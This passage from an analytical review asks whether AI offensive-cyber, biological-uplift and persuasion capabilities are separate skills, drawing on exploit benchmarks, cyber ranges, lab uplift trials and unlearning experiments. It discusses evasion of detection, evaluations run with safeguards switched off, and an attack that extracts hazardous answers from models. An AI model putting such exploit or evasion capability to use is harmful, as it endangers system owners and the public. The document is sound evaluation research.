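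Correlations between test scores also depend on how much the tested models differ. Desai and colleagues' open models ran from half a billion parameters to 685 billion, and in a group that varied, the weakest models will tend to come last on almost everything. Suppose a cyber test correlates with general capability at 0.86 across such a group, and a developer then looks only at leading models, whose general capability has half the standard deviation. If the relationship is otherwise the same, the correlation falls to about 0.64, and general capability accounts for about 42% of the variation in cyber scores instead of 74%. A general score could therefore be good for identifying models that are far too weak to worry about, but much less reliable for identifying the most dangerous of this year's best models.

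## Offensive cyber: one skill, several, or a by-product of coding?

Cyber has more detailed test results than biology or persuasion, partly because a computer can safely check whether a break-in worked. Most of these results compare a few models on many tasks. They can show whether cyber skills improve together from one model to the next, and whether models that tie on one kind of test also tie on another, but they cover too few models to show how strongly the skills correlate across models in general.

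### Skills that Anthropic did not aim for

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, and gave it to a limited group of companies and software developers so they could start securing important systems before similar models spread. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to build exploits, which are inputs or programs that use a flaw to make software do something its owner has not allowed. They attribute the skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model better at repairing flaws.

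Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash each model can cause, from a basic crash at tier 1 to complete control of the program at tier 5. When each model had one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the earlier models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275 crashes at tiers 1 and 2 and one at tier 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 at tiers 1 and 2, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5. In another test, Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

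The model therefore improved far more at the top of the ladder than at the bottom. A steady improvement in one general ability could produce this gap, even though the gap looks like evidence against such an ability. Suppose that a crash takes two correct moves and full control takes ten, and that better reasoning raises the chance of getting each move right from 60% to 90%. The chance of a crash then rises from 36% to 81%, a little more than double, while the chance of full control rises from 0.6% to 35%, nearly sixtyfold. If two models tied on one kind of test and scored very differently on another, that would be harder to explain with a single ability.

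Anthropic's statement describes what the company intended, not how much the model learned about security from ordinary training data. A controlled experiment would train one copy of a model further on general programming, with security material removed, and test whether it wrote better exploits. Even a clear result would only explain where the skills came from. Coding and offensive cyber could still be different skills, just as sprinting and swimming are different skills even though general fitness training improves both.

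The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that AI models' cyber and software skills improve at a similar pace. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of human expert work, that the model completes 80% of the time. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering, using results from METR, a research non-profit. Leaving out any one model moved the cyber estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, a range that includes the software figure, so the two rates are hard to tell apart.

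That is consistent with cyber skill being a by-product of coding, but also with companies working on coding and security at the same time. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from the same month, then far exceeded the cyber trend. AISI can't say precisely by how much, because both models completed its longest tasks almost every time.

### Single tasks and whole networks

Those tasks test specific skills in isolation. Many are "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a practice system to retrieve hidden text. AISI also runs cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack.

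AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished. In a chain of steps like this, a moderate gain in the average can separate a model that never finishes from one that sometimes does.

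Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI cautions that this doesn't necessarily mean the model is bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck on the ordinary computers that came first. The pass-or-fail result alone would have suggested a weakness in a skill the model hardly had a chance to use.

By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten. Two companies reached this level within weeks of each other, as we would expect if the skill follows from general progress, although both could also have trained their models on security tasks.

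The ranges had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. A model could therefore finish them with little skill at avoiding detection, though a real attacker might need that skill. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, and that these tests do not show whether it could attack well-defended ones.

### About fifteen benchmarks on one scale

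*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months). Both models were very probably ahead of trend, but the size of the gap between them is uncertain.

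An index of this kind usually gives each model one number for capability and each benchmark one number for difficulty, then fits a curve such as:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. The curve lets analysts compare models tested on different benchmarks, which is useful because companies rarely all report the same ones.

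But the formula gives each model a single capability even if the benchmarks test separate skills. Suppose there are fifteen equally difficult benchmarks, with D = 0 and a = 1, of which fourteen test building exploits and one tests finding flaws. A model that scores 73% on each exploit benchmark and 27% on the flaw-finding one averages 70%, so its fitted capability is about 0.85. If fourteen benchmarks tested finding flaws and one tested building exploits, the same model would average 30% and have a capability of about −0.85. A reader could not tell from either number that the model is good at one skill and poor at the other.

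The single scale is therefore an assumption. Supporting it would require showing that one number per model predicts scores on hidden benchmarks as well as two or three numbers do. Zhu ran this test on the economic benchmarks. Epoch AI built its index to compare models over time, and the results depend heavily on its choice of benchmarks. Most of them measure how well a model builds exploits. Four are difficulty levels of one AISI test set, and only one, from Microsoft, is explicitly about defence. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from big jumps on two exploit benchmarks, AISI's ranges, and a test of stealing simulated money from smart contracts, which are programs that hold digital currency. It would be more accurate to describe the model as seven months ahead at building exploits and carrying out attacks than at cyber in general.

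The benchmarks also allow different numbers of attempts. Some count only the first attempt, while OpenAI's ranges count a success if any of 16 attempts works. A model with a 10% chance on each independent attempt would score 10% under the first rule and about 81% under the second.

Testing whether cyber is a separate ability requires comparing a model's lead in cyber with its lead in everything else. A lead in cyber alone is not evidence of a separate ability. If Mythos Preview, which was seven months ahead of the trend in cyber, was also seven months ahead in general capability, its general lead would fully explain its cyber lead.

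### Finding flaws and building exploits

Epoch AI separates discovering flaws from developing exploits, and finds much stronger evidence of a jump in exploit development. Two benchmarks isolate that skill by telling the model about the flaw in advance. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on both.

ExploitBench uses 41 repaired flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Every model tested could trigger flaws, but of those run with the benchmark's standard software, only Mythos Preview gained full control of the program, which it did for 21 of the 41 flaws. One other model, run with a private scaffold, did so for two.

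On ExploitGym, which has 898 flaws in a wider range of software, Mythos Preview succeeded through the intended flaw on 157 tasks, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. Counting successes through other flaws raises the totals to 226 and 36. The lower figures are the right measure of the ability to exploit a given flaw, but there is good reason to prefer the higher ones when measuring danger, because an attacker can use any flaw that works.

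Epoch AI found no public benchmark for finding software flaws that was still hard enough to separate the best models. It instead counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations, which were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But companies were also spending far more on the search. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding.

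The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had reportedly already used several AI tools on its code, which allows a rough comparison with Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. This is a hard test on one unusually well-examined program, and a model cannot find flaws that other tools have already helped remove. Still, the result suggests that AI tools were already good at finding flaws before Mythos Preview, but not at building exploits. A month earlier, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

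A single model can also succeed at one skill and fail at the other. Carlini and colleagues describe a serious flaw that Mythos Preview found in software for running virtual machines but could not turn into a working exploit. But each skill can help the other. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms partly because it can test whether a suspected flaw is real by trying to exploit it. Human experts who reviewed 198 of the model's reports agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. A company using the model to search its own software would therefore spend less time on false or trivial reports, even if the model found no more flaws than its predecessor.

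### Skills that did not improve together

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show a mismatch between cyber tests that is hard to explain with a single ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares two of them with earlier closed models. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on 70 narrow cyber tasks, but on a cyber range called The Last Ones it fell below Sonnet 4.5, which AISI places behind the leading cyber models of its time. The other, GLM-5.2, had a smaller mismatch. It got as far on the range as Opus 4.5 and did as well on the narrow tasks as the newer Opus 4.6.

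A developer who tested DeepSeek V4-Pro only on narrow tasks would thus have overestimated how far it could get through a network. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them, and says it can't tell from the results whether a model stalls because it lacks cyber skill or because it can't plan and act over a long task. Evaluators could find out by giving the same models equally long tasks unrelated to security. If DeepSeek V4-Pro also fell behind on those, it would lack a general skill that attacks require.

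More recent tests compare two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor GPT-6 Astra. Irregular, a security-testing company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, splits performance into several kinds of task in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results for AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so members of the public should not get the same results.

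| Test | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | Irregular | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Irregular | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | Irregular | 51% | 52% |
| Attacks with many stages | Irregular | 27% | 59% |
| Current real-world software and hardware | Irregular | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Zero Energy | AISI | None | All completed runs |

Evasion scores had plenty of room to rise but barely did, while everything else improved. Evasion is also the best candidate for a skill that mainly attackers need, so the by-product account may fit evasion less well than it fits the parts of cyber that resemble ordinary programming.

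This is only one comparison, based on few tasks. The first three rows cover 22 challenges, and GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of them at least once. Both challenges it never solved must have been evasion tasks, since it always succeeded at the other two kinds. If there were only a handful of evasion tasks, one or two impossible ones could have held down its average on them.

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run on the Zero Energy range, where its predecessor had failed completely, but it did almost no better than its predecessor on Irregular's evasion tasks. So evasion, at least as Irregular measures it, was probably not the bottleneck on that range. A better-monitored network could have a different bottleneck, and the two models might then perform much more similarly.

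Irregular's results also cast doubt on how well people can rank cyber tasks on one scale of difficulty. Each challenge in its tests on real systems has a predicted difficulty level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the "easy" challenges, 15% of the "medium" ones and 17% of the "hard" ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither model solved any challenges in the highest category, "elite".

Once a model finishes a range every time, its success rate can't rise further, but its speed and cost can still improve. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs, with a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per solution. GPT-6 Astra, which solved it in all 11 completed runs, needed 42.6 hours and $429. The models tie on a simple ability-based test, but a criminal with a fixed budget could make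 about two and a half times as many attempts with the newer one.

### Nine flaws and a small model

These results come from models using scaffolds, and some of the skill may lie in the scaffold. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* with a very small language model of 1.2 billion parameters. They wrote a program of about 550 lines with nine deliberate flaws, then built a system to find them. Several copies of the model read the code in different roles, while conventional software searched for suspicious patterns, tried inputs the researchers had prepared, and recorded crashes.

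The full system found all nine flaws. When Riegler and colleagues removed the handcrafted parts but kept the same model and target, the model caused none of the nine crashes. It pointed to the right line of code for two flaws, but named the type of flaw correctly for only one.

Harding and Sharadin would let an evaluator credit the model with anything it can reliably do under some background conditions, including with tools. But here the model was credited with only one of the nine flaws, and another part of the system had already found that one. It would therefore be a mistake to give the model credit for the full score. The ability to find these flaws belonged to the system, and mostly to the people who had designed its conventional parts.

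Riegler and colleagues had also repeatedly improved the system against these same nine flaws, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would do on other software. The gap between nine and zero is more informative, but it comes from one program and a small model. A full experiment would also test a large model with and without the handcrafted parts.

Anthropic's tests suggest that a large model would depend on such parts much less. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview general programming tools, an isolated copy of the software, and a short request to find a security flaw. The model contributed far more to the result there, although the tools still mattered. The share of the ability that comes from the model can therefore differ between models, and an evaluator can find it by changing the model and the scaffold separately.

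### Which predictions hold for cyber

Treating cyber ability as a single skill works worst when predicting the results of one test from another. DeepSeek V4-Pro's results on narrow tasks poorly predicted its performance on a cyber range, and large gains in other areas did not predict performance on evasion. There are only a few such cases, but they involve the inferences a developer would most like to make from a cheap test.

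The general-capability version fits the evidence better, including Anthropic's account, the similar pace of cyber and software progress, and the near-simultaneous arrival of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If it is right, developers will struggle to remove offensive skill without harming useful programming. That is plausible if repairing and exploiting flaws improve together, but none of these studies tried to remove offensive skill. The weakness of this version is that it assumes coding, long-term planning and evasion always advance together.

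Anthropic's Firefox test supports the harm-based prediction that changes in the world can alter how dangerous a capability is. Mythos Preview's 181 exploits would be useless against anyone who had installed the next version of the browser, because Mozilla had fixed all the flaws by then.

The composite view fits this evidence best. Most of the skills involved seem to be general ones, such as coding and sustained planning, though evasion may be an exception. The target determines which skill limits an attack. These tests compare too few models to show whether cyber skills also correlate with each other beyond what general capability explains.

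## Biological uplift: what trials and removal experiments show

Nobody can safely check whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, so researchers have used indirect approaches. In trials, they give volunteers harmless tasks that resemble parts of the dangerous work and see whether an AI model helps, which tests whether "biological uplift" is one thing. In removal experiments, they try to remove hazardous biology from models and see whether the models keep their other knowledge and abilities. This tests whether hazardous biology is a separate body of knowledge.

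### Help with questions and plans

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, scores several biological skills separately. On open-ended biology questions, people with PhDs scored 38% and the best models scored up to 60% higher (about 61%). Models also beat experts at troubleshooting failed experiments. AISI says knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" to match the help a PhD researcher could give in a laboratory, so it also tests whether models can write protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for laboratory work.

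In one AISI study, non-experts wrote protocols for recovering a virus. Those using AI models had 4.7 times higher odds of writing a feasible protocol than those using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI rates model-written protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means something essential is missing. It has checked the scale by having selected protocols carried out in a laboratory.

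Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an odds ratio alone does not show how many people succeeded. A ratio of 4.7 would mean that about 34% of the AI group wrote a feasible protocol if 10% of the internet group did, or about 82% if half the internet group did. CSIS also points out that the result covers only writing a protocol, not producing a virus.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without science backgrounds did the written tests, alternating between the internet alone and the internet plus several AI models. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each under one condition. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a roughly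 3.5-fold increase. The paper's figure of "4.16× more accurate" is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), not a ratio of accuracies.

On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with models scored 0.277, experts without them 0.222, and novices without them 0.051. Models working alone usually scored higher than novices using them. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the best model scored 0.605 alone, while novices with access to models scored 0.422. Vaccaro and colleagues recommended including an AI-alone condition to catch people passing on the model's answer. Here it showed instead that novices got less out of the models than the models could do alone. A trial like this can therefore underestimate a model's ability, and a benchmark can overestimate what a novice will achieve with the model.

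Models showed no benefit on one long task, where novices with them scored 0.534 and novices without them scored 0.582. Everyone had received the published paper describing the central technique, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that participants therefore had to read rather than search for knowledge. If they are right, much of what the models contributed on other tasks was knowledge, which helped little here because participants already had it. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions and some models refused to help.

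### Eight weeks in a laboratory

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outscoring 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). It was unclear whether novices could use that knowledge to do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest trial of this question so far. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology content.

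Between June and August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks, which together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received a goal for each task but no instruction in how to reach it, and they had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

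The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) did so, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to models more than doubling it.

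Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial found no significant effect. People sometimes take this to mean that the models did not help, but the trial could not establish that.

Other measures slightly favoured the AI group. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The gap in success rates just missed statistical significance, but it was larger and significant among people who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, they pooled all five tasks and estimated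 that models multiply the success rate at a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that some skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. Such skills are tacit knowledge, which people usually gain by practice. A smaller pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, also tested whether a model could pass on tacit knowledge, but it had too few participants for a statistically significant result.

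People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. AISI, by contrast, says that novices in its internal laboratory studies were more likely to succeed if they interacted more with a model. Neither pattern shows how much the models helped, because heavy users may be more determined than others or may be stuck. AISI also says that novices in these studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had a model. Without a comparison group, that is weak evidence of uplift, since more than half of Hong and colleagues' internet group also grew cells.

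### A computer problem inside a laboratory trial

A later analysis of the same trial complicates the natural conclusion that models can supply knowledge but not dexterity. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models, concentrating on the DNA-assembly task. Before doing any hands-on work, participants had to select the right pieces of DNA and a suitable way to join them. This step can be done entirely on a computer, so models should have been good at it.

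The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them completed the task, so the hands-on work looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several wrong pieces along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 of the 77 people in the AI group had a plan that could have worked. The success rate for the task was therefore the product of two rates:

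29/77 × 12/29 ≈ 0.38 × 0.41 ≈ 0.16

Planning and hands-on work were about equally serious obstacles. If everyone had started with a correct plan and succeeded at the bench as often as those who did, 41% would have completed this task instead of 16%. The actual rate would probably have been lower, because people who planned correctly may also have been more careful at the bench, and 17 people never requested any materials. The calculation also covers only one of the three core tasks, so with better planning, producing the virus might have become the main obstacle instead.

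Rodriguez and colleagues report that the models often gave wrong advice in 2025, especially when questions were poorly worded, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, also cites evidence that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus. Both findings are reasons to expect a new trial to show more uplift. But they concern the quality of the advice, and the 2025 trial is a reason not to assume how much of that advice a novice will turn into finished work.

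### Why one uplift figure is misleading

| Study | What people had to do | Measure | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Write a feasible protocol | Odds ratio | 4.7 | 2.8 to 7.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Solve biology problems on a computer | Odds ratio | 4.16 | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Hong and colleagues | Complete a typical laboratory task (pooled estimate) | Ratio of success rates | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |
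| Hong and colleagues | Complete all three core laboratory tasks | Ratio of success rates | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

A gain on one of these tasks can be a poor guide to gains on the others, which suggests that biological uplift is not a single ability. Applying AISI's odds ratio of 4.7 to the internet group's 6.6% completion rate in the laboratory trial gives a prediction that about 25% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Experts and experienced forecasters made a similar mistake before the results came out, predicting 27% with models and 12% without.

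The gap between the laboratory result and AISI's is probably too large to be chance. The laboratory result converts to an odds ratio of about 0.78, with a rough interval from 0.2 to 3.0, and a difference this large from AISI's 4.7 would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. But the studies used different people, models and tasks, so they cannot show that the difference between writing and bench work caused the gap. A cleaner experiment would have the same novices write a plan and then carry it out, using the same models for both.

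Even the mental part of laboratory work seems to involve more than one ability. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of real research projects up to a point where the laboratory had to decide what to do next. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria for a good decision. They were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge, so a test of knowledge would have missed this weakness. The benchmark has only 20 tasks, and each agent tried each task once.

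Laboratory robots can turn part of the manual work into programming, which also moves the line between planning and bench work. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks that need both biology and software skills, reports that the leading models match or exceed human experts. In a real laboratory, one of OpenAI's 2025 models also wrote and ran the instructions for a liquid-handling robot, which completed a routine procedure. A person with access to such a robot has a different bottleneck from a novice working by hand, so the same model could give the two very different amounts of uplift.

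Under the composite view, biological capability is a set of distinct abilities, and how much each one matters depends on the actor's equipment and experience. The trials do not show whether biological knowledge is a distinct thing inside a model or just general capability applied to biology.

### Removing hazardous knowledge

Reynolds suggested testing whether abilities form a cluster by damaging one and seeing whether others get worse. Removing hazardous knowledge from a model is a test of this kind. The model should keep its other abilities if the knowledge is separable, but get worse at almost everything if hazardous biology is only general capability.

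Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt at such removal in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Partly to measure whether it had worked, they built WMDP, the test whose scores Ren and colleagues later found to track general capability. Academics and consultants first drew up threat models for biological, chemical and cyber attacks, covering each stage from early planning to the attack itself. They then wrote roughly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on what an attacker might need to know. To avoid publishing instructions for an attack, they asked about knowledge close to the most dangerous material, such as its precursors or components, and discarded any question that experts considered too sensitive.

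Harm therefore determines what WMDP covers. It includes questions about both laboratory science and getting around checks on DNA orders because the same attacker might need both. Li and colleagues intended a low score to suggest that a model lacks knowledge an attacker would need. They warned that a high score does not make a model dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan.

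Their method of removal, a form of "unlearning", adjusts a finished model by minimising a total of two penalties:

L = L_forget + α·L_retain

Both penalties apply to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The first, L_forget, pushes the activations on hazardous text towards those of a novice. To find this direction, the researchers told the model that it was a novice in a subject such as bioterrorism, then that it was an expert, and measured how its activations differed. The second, L_retain, discourages changes to the activations on ordinary text from Wikipedia. The number α (alpha) sets how strongly the method protects ordinary knowledge.

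They tried this on two models. The scores below are percentages, and guessing would give 25% on every test. MMLU is a broad test of academic knowledge.

| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cyber | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, after unlearning | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| Yi-34B, original | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
| Yi-34B, after unlearning | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 |

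The smaller model lost almost nine-tenths of its above-chance score on hazardous biology but only 1.5 points on general knowledge. This is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the general-capability view. Models with higher general capability scores also tend to score higher on hazardous biology, but most of the hazardous knowledge can be removed from a single model without losing most of its general knowledge.

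Unlearning was less precise in subjects close to the hazardous material. Scores in college biology and college computer science held up, but scores in introductory virology and computer security dropped sharply. One explanation is that harmless and hazardous virology are largely the same knowledge. Another is that the method was too imprecise, because it preserved the model's behaviour on encyclopedia text but didn't specify which parts of virology to keep. Li and colleagues hoped that better choices of text would make unlearning more precise. They did not try to remove hazardous chemistry because they were unsure that the safety benefit would justify the damage to general ability.

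They also tested whether unlearning had removed the knowledge or only kept it out of the models' answers. Simple classifiers trained to read the correct answers from the unlearned models' activations did only slightly better than guessing. An automated attack extracted answers from the original Yi-34B within 50 steps but produced only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500, although they tried it on just one question from each subject. Scores on 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish fell about as much as scores on the public ones, so the unlearning also affected questions outside the published test.

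However, successful removal does not show that "hazardous biology" is a natural category. Earlier researchers had used unlearning to erase individual facts and fictional universes, and a developer could presumably remove a list of unrelated facts too. Removal can show that a body of knowledge is separable from the rest, but people still have to choose what goes into it, and Li and colleagues chose on the basis of harm.

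### Filtering the training data

Unlearning starts with a model that already has the knowledge. A developer can instead filter hazardous documents out of the training data so that the model never learns from them. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) examines this approach as a way to build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. Such safeguards matter more for these models because users can switch off external filters and train away the model's refusals.

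In principle, filtering also allows a cleaner experiment than unlearning. A developer could train two models identically, except that one model's training data lacks the hazardous documents. Any consistent difference between the models would come from those documents. With unlearning, it is hard to tell whether damage comes from losing the knowledge or from the procedure.

AISI reports early evidence that removing certain harmful data sources can stop models from learning harmful capabilities while preserving benign ones, but adds that nobody yet knows how targeted or effective the technique can be in practice. Li and colleagues noted that a user who can train a filtered model further may be able to restore the missing knowledge.

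Users may not even need to do that, because they could paste a scientific paper into the prompt or give the model a search tool. For a full test of filtering, evaluators would therefore ask the model the hazardous questions twice, first without help and then with the relevant documents in the prompt. If the model fails at first but succeeds with the documents, filtering has removed the knowledge but not the skill of using it. If it still fails, either filtering has also removed some skill, or the documents did not contain enough information for anyone to succeed.

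In Zhang and colleagues' study, the task on which models gave novices no advantage was roughly the human version of this test. Once everyone had the central paper, people without AI did about as well as people with it. In LabBench, by contrast, agents had the knowledge and the records but still chose the wrong experiment. Filtering could not have caused that failure, and giving the agents more documents might not fix it.

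The protection from filtering depends on how easily an attacker can find the missing information. Filtering should help little if one well-known paper contains everything the model needs, and more if the information is scattered across hundreds of sources and a novice would not know what to look for. A closed-book test cannot measure how much safer the public is, because the filtered model would get the same score in both cases.

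### Removing knowledge without removing skill

In Li and colleagues' study, both models fell close to chance on the cyber questions, as they did on the biology questions. But their cyber scores started less than 21 points above chance, so they had much less room to fall. More importantly, the scores do not show whether the models lost knowledge, skill or both. Some questions covered common hacking tools and others required reasoning about code, but all were multiple-choice, so none required a model to find a mistake in a large program and write a working exploit for it.

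If Anthropic is right that Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits came from general improvements in areas such as coding, filtering out security textbooks would leave the most important sources of that skill in place, and a developer who wanted to remove them would have to make the model worse at programming. An attacker looking for a flaw also normally has to give the model the target's code or access to the target, so the model works largely from information in front of it. Filtering helps least in that situation.

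Li and colleagues accepted that knowledge is especially likely to be dual-use in cybersecurity, where removing it could harm defenders as much as attackers. They suggested that companies offer the public an unlearned model and give approved users, such as security professionals and virologists, the original. This controls who has the capability without anyone having to separate its harmless and harmful parts.

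Hazardous biology has so far been easier to separate because much of what models contributed was specialised knowledge, which a developer can at least try to identify in the training data. That may be changing. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that AI agents can increasingly do some biological design work themselves with specialised software, whereas earlier models could only explain to a person how to use it. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* and found that they could take the first steps in operating such tools.

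When an agent runs biological software for a user, much of the biological knowledge is in the software. The agent mainly needs ordinary programming skills to choose the right program, get it running and deal with its errors. Filtering virology out of a language model's training data might leave it unable to judge whether a design made biological sense, which could be a serious handicap for a novice. An expert could judge the design without help and still use the agent to run the software.

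## Persuasion: do different tests measure the same thing?

Persuasion is harder to check than a break-in or a cell culture because success means changing someone else, and researchers disagree about which change to count. In one test, a model tries to win support for a policy. In another, it tries to get its partner to give it money, and in a third, to trick its partner into saying a secret word. Developers often report such results together under "persuasion", as though they measured the same ability.

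Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, checked whether different persuasion tests measure the same thing. They adapted nine published automated tests to a shared set-up and ran them on the same fifteen models, from the small Llama-3.2-3B to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-4.1-mini was the listener and GPT-4o the judge in tests that needed them. Because the tests use different scoring units, the researchers compared how each test ranked the models. A rank correlation of 1 means that two tests ranked the models in the same order, and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated.

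One of the nine tests, a debate between three AI agents, gave unstable results, so the main analysis uses the other eight. The average rank correlation between pairs of these eight tests was 0.25, and no pair exceeded 0.73. Across all nine tests, seven different models came first. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two tests and last on another.

Random error could produce low agreement, but it is an unlikely cause here. To measure a test's reliability, Dementaviciute and colleagues repeatedly split its items into random halves and compared the scores from each half. The eight tests had reliabilities between 0.82 and 0.99. A standard formula then estimates how well two tests would agree without random error:

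corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

If both tests had a reliability of 0.9, correcting for measurement error would raise an observed correlation of 0.25 only to 0.28. Both reliabilities would have to be about 0.36 for a true correlation of 0.7, a common standard for two measures of the same thing, to appear as 0.25. Even with cautious estimates of reliability, the correction raised the average correlation only to 0.29. The choice of models matters more, because with just fifteen models the interval around 0.25 runs from 0.00 to 0.50, though even 0.50 would be modest agreement.

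The tests were consistent mainly in identifying the weak models. The average correlation between tests was 0.35 among the ten models that the researchers ran themselves, and 0.00 among the five leading models. Five models are too few for a precise estimate, and similar models are harder to rank. Still, the leading models matter most to a company deciding whether to track persuasion as a dangerous capability.

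### Rational persuasion and manipulation

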